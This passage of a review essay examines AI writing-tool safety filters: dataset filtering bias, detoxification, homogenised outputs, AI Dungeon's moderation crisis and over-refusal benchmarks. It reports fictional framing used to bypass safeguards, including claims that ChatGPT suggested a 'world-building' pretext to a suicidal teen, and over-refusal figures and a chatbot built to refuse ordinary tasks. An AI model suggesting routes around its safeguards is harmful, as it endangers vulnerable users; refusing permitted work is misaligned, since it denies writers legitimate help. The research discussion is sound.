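The study also found that a user can avoid a topic without being blocked. The woman who disliked the imitation said she avoided using AI for anything explicitly about her race. She wouldn't ask ChatGPT for a lesson plan on Black history, because she expected it to mention the highlights and leave out their consequences. This is also self-censorship, at least within the tool, but it came from distrust, which a more lenient filter wouldn't remove.

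Many of the same people valued the tools for professional writing. They used them to polish emails and job applications, where defaulting to standard English can help even though it spoils a text to a friend. One thought the tools could help Black people communicate confidently with others around the world. Taylor and colleagues found the same split. Several artists in their study used GPT-4 for cover letters, and a fan-fiction writer who got few ideas from it thought it was "pretty good" at polishing her prose.

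### Who the studies reach

Studies this small can reveal a problem but can't measure how common it is. If 5% of all writers had a certain problem, a random sample of 13 would have about an even chance of including no one who had it. None of these samples was random. The comedians already used AI in their work and were probably more tolerant of it than most of their colleagues. Gao and colleagues searched Reddit for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", which finds people with complaints but misses writers who had no trouble. Most of Basoah and colleagues' participants had degrees, and the lead researcher recruited partly through his own social networks.

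People who reject AI are mostly missing from this evidence. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews from spring 2024 with queer artists, about half of whom took part in fan communities. At least half of the artists interviewed never used generative AI. Filters were not the reason, and a better filter would be unlikely to persuade them to use it.

Larger surveys of professionals point to financial worries instead. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) surveyed 137 professional fiction writers and found that the central concern of the queer and disabled respondents was their precarious livelihoods. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% of 258 published novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income. Writers who expect AI to take their livelihoods may not care much whether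 it will write sexual content.

Amateur writers are probably the most likely to run into filters. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that about half of the fiction prompts it examined were for fan fiction and more than a quarter were sexually explicit, and it describes both figures as underestimates. Two of Taylor and colleagues' 13 participants wrote fan fiction. Developers would learn more about everyday blocking by interviewing more people who use chatbots for romance and erotica than by holding another workshop with professionals.

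### Writers who want limits

Some users welcome the filters. Gao and colleagues found posts approving of moderation in three of the six tools. One user was relieved that ChatGPT's image generator refused to make pornography, because fake pictures could be used as evidence of adultery. Most of the artists in Taylor and colleagues' study disliked the restrictions, but one man said he could think of "a bunch of things" he wouldn't want the models used for.

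People can also encounter too little filtering. One participant in Basoah and colleagues' study got racist rhetoric from a chatbot soon after it joined his workplace chat, and he concluded that racist white people had built it. Supporters of firm blocking predict this reaction to abuse that nobody requested.

The comedians disagreed about who should set the limits. One wanted less moderation because writers can throw away anything bad, and another accepted filters as long as performers controlled them. A third was horrified by the idea of an AI attempting offensive jokes that comedians can get away with because they belong to the group being joked about. An AI belongs to no such group, so some writers may want to keep these jokes for themselves even if the tool can write them well.

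A few writers might welcome refusals of harmless requests. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) set up a chatbot to turn down ordinary tasks, such as outlining a story that would connect two paragraphs, and asked 22 creative writers what they thought. The chatbot sometimes told the writer what she would miss by using AI, and sometimes suggested an activity such as visiting a café for inspiration. The refusals came in several tones, including humorous, romantic and critical. Whether writers found them useful depended on the stage of the work, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted AI to play.

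This is weak support for safety filters, because the chatbot was pushing writers to do the work themselves and wasn't forbidding any subject. A writer who is happy to write her own outline may still be angry when the tool won't edit the scene she writes from it. In a preliminary round with eight writers, one told Qin and colleagues that a refusal would be more acceptable if it came with "a reasonable reason". The stock notices that Reddit users complained about gave no reason.

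## Loss of voice without a refusal

A writer who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong, but the woman whose queer poem came back full of "hidden love" had no warning. Safety measures could be responsible, since they affect what a model learns from, which words it avoids and which replies its training rewards. But developers also remove badly written pages from the training data, and raters reward clarity and cheerfulness as well as caution. If a model writes timidly because raters enjoy pleasant prose, loosening the safety rules won't help the novelist who wants a convincing villain.

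Most studies of lost voice can't show that a safety measure caused the loss, because they don't compare two versions of a model that differ only in that measure.

### Text removed before training

The best-documented case is C4, a collection of web pages from 2019 that Google used to train its T5 models. Its makers deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which included slurs but also "sex". The list originally served to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step.

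The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. On average they were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed. A rule that deletes a whole page for one listed word removes long pages more often, because they are more likely to contain one. It would almost certainly delete a novel posted as a single page. Only 31% of the removed pages fell into mainly sexual topics. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

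The list also removed 42% of the pages that Dodge and colleagues classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in white-aligned English. Of the removed pages they read, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" had nothing offensive or sexual in them.

The dialect figures are rough because they come from a program trained on tweets. African American English made up only 0.07% of C4 after filtering, and would have made up about 0.11% without the word list. The list made the shortage worse, but most of the shortage must have other causes, such as what people publish on the web, the other cleaning steps, or dialect that the program failed to recognise.

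Some of those other cleaning steps are unrelated to safety, such as quality filters, which delete text that looks badly written or unlike a trusted source. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and English-language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. Removing the 10% of pages that one filter scored as least like Wikipedia removed 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma". Several filters also gave low scores to pages from Asia. But amateurs did better than the researchers expected. The filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', and essayists did unusually well under a filter modelled on GPT-3's. Lucy and colleagues didn't measure race or gender.

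Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested harm filters and quality filters on the same samples of web text. They searched the samples for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many each filter removed. The table gives the results for four of their seven filters. "Postcolonial" refers to people with origins in former colonies, including minorities such as African Americans.

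| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The two harm filters removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, while the two quality filters did the reverse. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, so some of the gap reflects pornography. The quality filters also removed far more text. A developer who applied the word list and then the Reddit-based filter would probably end up with a larger share of women's names than at the start, contrary to what critics of safety filtering would predict. However, the quality filters were poor substitutes for harm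 filters, since they kept more than two-thirds of the sentences that the harm filters flagged.

A follow-up paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also covered transgender people. The word list flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned them and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Llama Guard flagged 38% and 22%, so a story about a trans character could also be flagged after a model had written it. But these percentages come only from sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had already flagged, so they don't show how much writing about trans people filtering removes overall.

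Two annotators judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the training-data filters flagged, including one that named an African-American drag queen among a work's "most compelling characters". However, Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and those probably include the filters' least certain decisions.

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences of queer slang for *SLAyiNG* from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, all judged harmless by annotators. One classifier that developers have used to clean training data flagged 8% of them, and another toxicity classifier flagged 31%. The researchers also measured how well small language models trained on 25 different mixtures of text predicted the slang. With every mixture, the models did worse on slang from African-American and Latine communities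 than on other queer slang. The mixtures differ in much more than their safety filters, and rarer slang is harder for any model to learn, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from filtering.

Unlike these studies, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared models that differed only in a safety filter, though on a small scale. The researchers started with a collection in which 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. They trained one model on the full collection, another after removing the toxic sentences, and a third after removing the same number of harmless sentences instead. Both removals slightly reduced performance, but only removing the toxic sentences substantially reduced measured bias. The filter therefore caused the fall in bias, and the loss of performance came from having less text.

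Researchers could use the same three models to test voice by asking each to continue dialogue in several dialects. A larger test would be expensive but possible. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of dangerous knowledge of biology, trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of a collection of about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Its stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Researchers could use the same methods with a filter for sex or slurs.

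Developers still use such filters. The makers of Beam, a model from November 2026, removed "not safe for work" material from its training text and plan more tailored filters for individual harms, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). How much fiction such a filter removes depends on its definitions. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) points out that researchers who found toxic language in a collection of books counted flirtation as toxic, and says a novel would be "rather dull" without it.

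### Steering a model away from toxic language

Detoxification means adjusting a trained model, or the way it picks words, so it produces less abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tried four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One gave the model further training on harmless comments. Two adjusted its word choices during generation, one using a second model and the other a classifier. The last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

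One measure of the damage from detoxification was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. One detoxification method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high.

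Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. Given the start of a tweet about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, one model produced "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". A Black novelist who asked such a model to continue her grandfather's dialogue could get similar nonsense instead of a refusal.

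The cause was probably the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Like the classifiers already described, these labels tend to associate dialect and identity words with toxicity. A model trained on them to avoid toxic text therefore also learns to avoid dialect and identity words.

This experiment isolates the effect of a safety measure because each detoxified model can be compared with the original GPT-2. The training comments differed in style from the test tweets, which could have made every result worse, but that wouldn't explain why results worsened more for one dialect than for another.

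It's less clear that the finding holds for current tools, because their developers rely heavily on preference training and the models are far more capable than GPT-2. The problem with the labels may well persist, given that Mire and colleagues found a bias towards standard English in preference training. But we can't infer from that preference in scoring, or from the GPT-2 figures, how much worse the finished model writes dialect.

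Beam's developers already have most of what a modern version of the test would need. They trained one model for general ability and another for safety, then trained a final model to imitate both. They could train a second version of the final model to imitate only the general-ability model, ask both versions for the grandfather's dialogue, and have speakers of African American English compare the results.

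### How preference training narrows replies

Preference training can reduce originality even when raters don't dislike it. Suppose that, when asked for a metaphor about time, a model compares it to a river in 50% of replies, a thief in 30% and a glacier in 20%. In the standard mathematical description, preference training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Here r is the reply's score, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point.

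If raters slightly prefer familiar images, the multipliers might be 4 for the river, 2 for the thief and 1 for the glacier. The shares then become 71%, 21% and 7%. A small shared preference can become a strong habit because, with β at 0.1, the river gets four times the glacier's multiplier by scoring only about 0.14 higher.

One measure of variety is the effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each idea's share of the replies. Three equally common metaphors give an effective number of 3. In the example, this number falls from 2.8 to 2.1. The model can still produce all three metaphors, but its output is about as varied as if it used two equally often.

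Language models often repeat themselves, even on open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 such requests, based on real users' messages, and collected 50 replies to each from every model. In 79% of these sets of 50, the average similarity between pairs of replies was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Different companies' models also overlapped. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's models gave the same motto word for word, though that's less surprising because the same company made both.

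Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each reply in a set. Models that score replies matched the human ratings less well when the raters' tastes differed. This fits the idea that preference training rewards consensus, but it doesn't prove that the scoring caused the repetition.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the replies are concentrated but question what the similarity scores mean. Two replies to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor, for example, typically score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. On this evidence, the replies do repeat ideas, but less than the original scores suggest.

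Schaeffer and colleagues then asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies. Among replies that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of different metaphors was 1.86. Time produced some of the least varied metaphors of the 12 subjects they tried, so metaphors for love or food may be less predictable.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may only be copying a human habit. Neither study compares the models with human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect metaphors from people online, but they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

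Safety training is unlikely to be the main cause of this repetition. Jiang and colleagues had screened out toxic requests, and a glacier is a harmless subject. They suggest that companies may share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote. Still, safety training on dark subjects could also affect how models write about harmless ones, and neither study compared a model before and after that training.

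Researchers could test whether safety examples or ordinary tuning makes a model's villains blander by tuning three copies of the same model. The first would learn from ordinary writing requests, the second from those requests plus safety examples, and the third from those requests plus one extra harmless request for each safety example. If the second copy wrote blander villains than the third, the safety examples would be responsible. If the second and third wrote equally bland villains, and both were blander than the original model's, ordinary tuning would be the better explanation.

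Writers can recover some variety themselves by changing their prompts. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about a third of the replies they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference small enough to be chance, and they didn't check whether the metaphors were good. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a more demanding method, training a model further on passages from 150 books spread evenly across genres. Most commercial tools don't let writers retrain the model.

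### What happens to a writer's own text

A tool can also change text that the writer composes herself. Researchers at Cornell University asked 118 people, about half in India and half in the United States, to write about subjects such as their favourite food, holiday and actor. Half of each group had an AI assistant that suggested text. People who used it wrote more like one another than people who didn't, according to eWeek's *AI Writing Assistants Guilty of 'Cultural Stereotyping and Language Homogenization'* (2025). The assistant suggested pizza as a food and Christmas as a holiday, and when Indian participants typed "S" for an actor, it offered Scarlett Johansson instead of Shah Rukh Khan. Indian participants accepted about 25% of the suggestions, compared with 19% for Americans, but spent more time correcting them.

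Because half of the participants wrote unaided, the experiment isolates the effect of the assistant, but not of any part of its training. Safety training is an unlikely explanation for these suggestions, since Christmas is no safer a subject than Diwali. A shortage of Indian writing in the training data is more likely. Researchers could test this by giving Indian writers the same model before and after its safety training.

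An assistant can also influence a writer's ideas. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested text that argued for one side. People who saw a suggestion about a topic were more likely to cover it in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted directly. In interviews with 19 participants, writers described judging and developing the assistant's ideas before they had finished thinking of their own.

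The researchers had told the assistant to be biased, so the study does not measure how far safety training biases a normal assistant. But the same process could affect the novelist's scene of racist abuse. If an assistant keeps suggesting that the customer apologise, she may start to consider an apology even if she never accepts a suggested sentence.

The tone of an assistant's suggestions can also affect whether writers feel a text is theirs. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024), 738 Americans wrote an email asking for a promotion, either alone or with self-assured or hesitant suggestions from GPT-4. The assistant wrote 55% of the average email when its suggestions were self-assured and 45% when they were hesitant. Participants who got self-assured suggestions also felt less control and were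 less likely to feel that the email was theirs. Men and participants of other genders responded similarly.

Kadoma and colleagues produced both tones by giving the same model a short instruction. A company could therefore flatten a writer's voice with hidden instructions, without changing the model's training. An experiment on safety training would have to keep those instructions the same for everyone.

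A study of whether safety training softens novelists' villains would also have to examine the writing itself. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control and didn't notice the assistant's influence, so novelists may not be able to say whether a tool has changed their villains. Researchers would learn more by giving some novelists an assistant with safety training and others the same assistant without it, then asking readers who don't know which assistant each novelist used to compare the villains.

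## Abuse that arrives as a creative request

Some people do use fiction to get harmful text from writing tools, as supporters of firm blocking say, but these requests carry different dangers, and a filter that works for one may be useless for another. Sexual content about children is objectionable whoever reads it. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even in a story, because someone could follow them. A chapter about suicide may be harmless to most readers but dangerous to one who is considering it.

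### AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, a text game, the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a small Utah company, launched it in December 2019 with an openly available OpenAI model and switched to the much stronger GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most of its customers, but not Latitude, to use OpenAI's filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content. Some players used the game to write adult fiction, deleting suggestions they didn't like and keeping the stories private.

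The game also wrote sexual material that nobody had requested. Within months of the launch, players noticed that it sometimes put children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that removed suggestions containing certain words, but some players thought this improved the erotica, because the model used analogies and euphemisms instead. For a time Latitude also tried replacing the word "rape" with "respect", which would have made nonsense of a survivor's story.

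In April 2021, OpenAI said a new monitoring system had found AI Dungeon players typing words that led the game to describe sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI told Latitude, the game's developer, to act immediately. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," Altman said. Latitude gives a different account of how the issue was first raised. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says Latitude learned that players were publishing such stories and brought the matter to OpenAI. The companies agree about what players had generated, and Latitude supported the ban.

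According to Latitude, OpenAI gave it a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own. OpenAI also required Latitude to have people read players' stories, and Latitude believed it might lose access to the model if it didn't comply.

Latitude switched the filter on without telling players. The filter blocked a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes how it flagged one player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player swore. In another of that player's stories, it blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of scenes that the filter should have caught but missed.

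These mistakes suggest that the filter relied on words associated with children or sex and largely ignored what was happening in the story. A better filter could have avoided most of them, so they are weak evidence against the ban itself and stronger evidence against rushing a filter. Latitude had about 20 employees and had to build its filter quickly for a game whose stories could be about anything.

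Latitude also banned some players automatically, and later admitted that some of those bans were mistakes. Some other players lost their accounts over text that the filter had correctly flagged but the game had written. Players discovered sexual material about children in the text that Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude then found more in the training data for OpenAI's original model. The game could therefore add such material to an innocent story. A writing tool that punishes users for what appears in a conversation needs to record which words came from the user and which from the model.

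Players were angriest about human review. Latitude said that if a moderator decided the filter had flagged a story correctly, the moderator might also read the player's other stories. One player told Vice that they had used the game to work through being sexually assaulted as a child, because they could pause or rewrite a scene whenever they needed to. This player didn't feel that the new system, under which a stranger might read their stories, was meant to protect people like them.

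Many players cancelled their subscriptions or tried to punish the company with bad reviews, and the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Some moved to NovelAI, a new tool built on an open model that OpenAI didn't control. NovelAI's chat server gained more than 6,000 members in a few days. CoreWeave, which supplied its computing, later reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users after about three months.

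Those who moved probably included people writing about adults, people who objected to having their stories read, and some of the people OpenAI wanted to stop. Nobody has shown how many were in each group. The ban may have prevented little abuse if anyone determined to write it could go elsewhere, though OpenAI could reasonably reply that it didn't want its own model used to write such stories. Latitude ended human review in August 2021 and later changed its main AI supplier. It now says that no human moderates unpublished stories and that players rarely have trouble with its filters.

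### Sexual content about children

The AI Dungeon players who requested sexual stories about children wanted the stories themselves, so there was no hidden purpose for a filter to detect. If such text is harmful in itself, which is the assumption behind OpenAI's rules, it is still harmful when presented as fiction. Malcolm and Keisha D reject that assumption when no real child is involved.

Their argument doesn't cover all text. OpenAI reports that some users upload images of real abuse and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail. A written description of those images has a real victim, even if the user changes the child's name and calls it a short story.

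The fictional frame matters more for stories that portray abuse without sexualising the child. A survivor's novel might show how a man who sexually abused a girl chose her, won over her parents and got her alone, with nothing written to arouse the reader. Latitude's 2021 rules banned fantasy content that "depicts, encourages, or promotes the sexualization of minors". Read literally, "depicts" covers this novel as well as the stories Latitude wanted to stop. A filter could instead judge whether the prose itself presents the child sexually, which doesn't require knowing who wrote it. Difficult cases would remain, such as a novel narrated by the abuser.

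The penalties for a mistake are changing. In September 2025, OpenAI said it banned offenders immediately. On 16 November 2026, it announced a more gradual approach for ChatGPT in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT will interrupt with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the user to specialist help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI will also delete the flagged conversation and pause the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

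OpenAI's ChatGPT warnings cover prompts that seek material sexualising children, so they could apply to written stories as well as images. OpenAI developed the warnings with child-protection groups, and Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of them, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

For a survivor whose chapter the filter flags by mistake, a day's pause is much better than a permanent ban. But losing the conversation could be worse than the pause. If she had been drafting in the chat, she would lose both the chapter and the text she needed to show that the filter was wrong. OpenAI could instead lock the conversation until a person had reviewed it, then delete it if the abuse was deliberate and restore it if it was not.

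### Instructions inside a story

Putting a harmful request in literary form can make a model less likely to refuse it. Supporters of firm blocking point out that a bomb recipe is just as usable when it appears in a thriller.

But fiction rarely needs those steps. Suppose a thriller writer wants a scene in which a chemist makes a poison in a rented kitchen while the landlady knocks at the door. Readers have to believe that the chemist knows what she is doing, but few would notice that the quantities were missing. The tool can describe the smell, the shaking hands and the lie about burnt onions, and leave out anything that would help a poisoner. A softened answer weakens this scene much less than it weakens the novelist's scene of racist abuse, which depends on what the customer says.

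Writers who pride themselves on technical accuracy would have to find the details the tool withholds elsewhere or do without them. That seems a small loss when the details could help someone kill, but it would be unreasonable for the tool to also refuse to explain how a detective interprets a bloodstain.

A filter for instructions should therefore check whether a reader could use the passage to do harm, regardless of how grim the story is. Many filters don't separate the two. OpenAI's older filter flagged more than two-thirds of the real television scripts in the study by Mahomed and colleagues, mostly for violence, though a show like *Daredevil* is unlikely to include usable instructions for making a bomb. A filter that scores violence in general flags fight scenes and can miss accurate bomb-making instructions written in a calm tone.

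OpenAI is moving towards limiting information regardless of the user's stated reason. On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give narrower answers about weapons and security systems to users it classifies as teenagers. The limits apply even when a question "appears harmless" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*), so a teenager who says the question is for a story should get the same answer as one who gives no reason.

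OpenAI's announced rules also limit reconstructions of past mass attacks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). This could affect more writers than the rule on weapons, since novels, plays and memoirs about real shootings often follow the day hour by hour. A teacher's account of hiding with her class needs the order of events and the sounds in the corridor, but not how the attacker chose his equipment or got past a locked door. She could still write most of her chapter with the tool if OpenAI's filter can distinguish between these details, but not if the filter blocks any request that names the school.

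### A reader in crisis

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT helped their son explore ways to end his life. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), drawing on New York Times reporting, says that ChatGPT suggested a helpline "again and again", but the boy got past its safeguards by saying he was writing a story. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* adds that the chatbot itself had suggested presenting the requests as "writing or world-building".

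OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, it called the death a tragedy and said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI further argues that he tricked the chatbot by pretending to ask on behalf of a character, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. The case was still ongoing in March 2026.

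Both accounts include a fictional pretext, but they differ on who is to blame. If ChatGPT offered the pretext, as eWeek reports, it is hard to call the boy's use of it a trick. Even if he thought of it himself, a 16-year-old in distress isn't much like an adult trying to defeat a filter for gain.

A tool that ignored every claim to be writing fiction might still have failed the boy. OpenAI said after the suit that its safeguards can "degrade" over long exchanges, the Daily Journal reported. Axios quotes one of his last messages, which was about himself and not a character, and the chatbot answered that as well.

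A writing tool can leave out any suicide method that a reader could copy, without deciding whether the user is a novelist or a person in danger. A novel about a suicidal man needs moments like his silences at dinner and the friend who almost rings him, and it can include these without giving such a method.

Other passages are harder to judge. Suppose two people ask for help writing a suicide note, one for a character in a novel and the other for themselves. The notes could be identical, like the two requests for a page of racist abuse described earlier, and only the users' previous messages might show which request is dangerous. According to eWeek, Adam Raine had told ChatGPT months before his death that he felt emotionally numb and saw no meaning in life. After a message like that, a writing tool should still take into account what the user has said about himself, even if he asks for a story.

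This approach would sometimes misjudge memoirists. A woman writing about her own suicide attempt ten years ago might describe it in the same words as someone planning another. The tool could ask how she is now and keep helping with the chapter, apart from details of method. Ending the conversation could hurt her whether or not the tool had judged her correctly. Filters are also poor at detecting this kind of danger, as Kim and colleagues found when they tested them on counselling transcripts, so a developer couldn't safely leave the decision to an ordinary moderation classifier.

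State attorneys general have since made similar accusations on a larger scale. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts, and Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they weren't. As examples, the states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and delusions. They also allege that it helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

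These suits are relevant to creative writing mainly because they allege that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, and one way people try to do so is by claiming to write fiction. The suits could still affect novelists, because a company facing nine states in court risks far more from one terrible reply than from refusing to help with thousands of chapters, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer a strict filter.

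Kentucky's suit against the companion service Character.AI concerns role-play more directly. In November 2025 the company removed open-ended chats for users under 18, but a new feature called Stories lets them set up scenarios between chatbots. The Kentucky Attorney General complains that these include explicit and romantic stories. Character.AI's change makes sense if the danger lies in a child's relationship with a chatbot, because a story about other characters should then be safer. But Kentucky also objects to what the stories contain. If the state is right, turning role-play into ordinary fiction removes only part of the harm.

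### How often it happens

These cases show that abuse through fiction happens and can be serious, but they don't show how common it is. The best-known number from AI Dungeon comes from a player who found a security flaw in April 2021 and downloaded several hundred thousand adventures. In a sample of 188,000, 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. Latitude declined to give Wired its own figure. The later study *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that more than a quarter of fiction prompts were sexually explicit. Neither figure measures how much of the explicit writing involved children.

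OpenAI publishes counts of its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it explains that several reports can concern the same user or the same piece of content. The total therefore isn't a count of offenders, much less of abusive stories.

OpenAI's November 2026 announcement gave more useful figures, but only for images. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 20, so the abusive share of flags would rise from 20% to about 38%. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another early tester, invideo AI, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. It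 makes sense that this rate is lower, since fal counted only the flags the classifier was surest of, and a company may not ban everyone whose image it flags.

The dispute lacks a similar figure for writing, the share of blocked creative requests that were abusive. The company that runs the tool is in the best position to measure this. Outsiders can't simply assemble a set of the worst material, as Proebsting and colleagues did with comments and plots, and OpenAI says US law prevents even its own staff from testing models with child abuse material, including simulated material.

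A company could answer the question with two samples. Suppose a tool receives 1,000,000 creative requests and blocks 20,000. Reviewers read 1,000 of the blocked requests and find that 300 were abusive, which implies about 6,000 in all. They also read 10,000 of the allowed requests and find ten that the tool should have blocked, which implies about 980 among all 980,000 allowed requests. On these invented numbers, the tool catches about 86% of the abuse and wrongly blocks 1.4% of harmless requests. The first sample's estimate is fairly precise, but the second's rests on only ten cases, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 93%. Reviewing also means reading private drafts, which drove players away from AI Dungeon, so the company should ask for permission or use conversations that users have agreed to share. People who intend abuse are unlikely to agree, so a sample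 based on consent would understate how much abuse there is.

The company would need to report each danger separately, because a single percentage for all creative requests would hide the differences between them. If 70% of the stories a tool blocked for giving weapons instructions did contain them, few people would want a looser filter. If only 2% of the stories blocked for mentioning suicide came from someone in danger, the filter could still be worth having if it offered help and let the writer continue instead of blocking the story.

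Reviewers could also use logs to compare how often the tool answered requests they had judged abusive when those requests were presented as stories and when they were made directly. If the rates were the same, developers would have little reason to treat novelists with extra suspicion. A higher rate for stories would support the argument for firm blocking, but people who invent a story may also be asking for different things, so reviewers would have to compare requests for similar material.

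According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If the report includes the share of blocked stories that reviewers confirmed as abusive, it could settle whether most blocked writers are innocent. The two sides could then debate how many innocent writers a tool may block to stop one abuser.

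## Making one rule more accurate

Developers who want more accurate filters would keep one rule for every writer but apply it with more attention to context. Researchers have tried this by changing a model's training, its internal calculations, or the way developers score its replies, and by using separate guard models. A method works if the tool answers more of the harmless requests without answering more of the harmful ones. Nearly all the tests so far use short questions, not fiction.

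### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such questions by hand, including one about the best way to gut a fish. They slightly edited these questions to make 200 harmful counterparts, so that a model couldn't pass by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to particular words.

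A few questions mention films, games or fictional characters. One model replied that it was "not ethical or appropriate" to blow up a fake hospital in a film. GPT-4 answered most of the test but refused 13 of the 25 questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. However, the test consists entirely of one-sentence questions, with no requests to write a scene.

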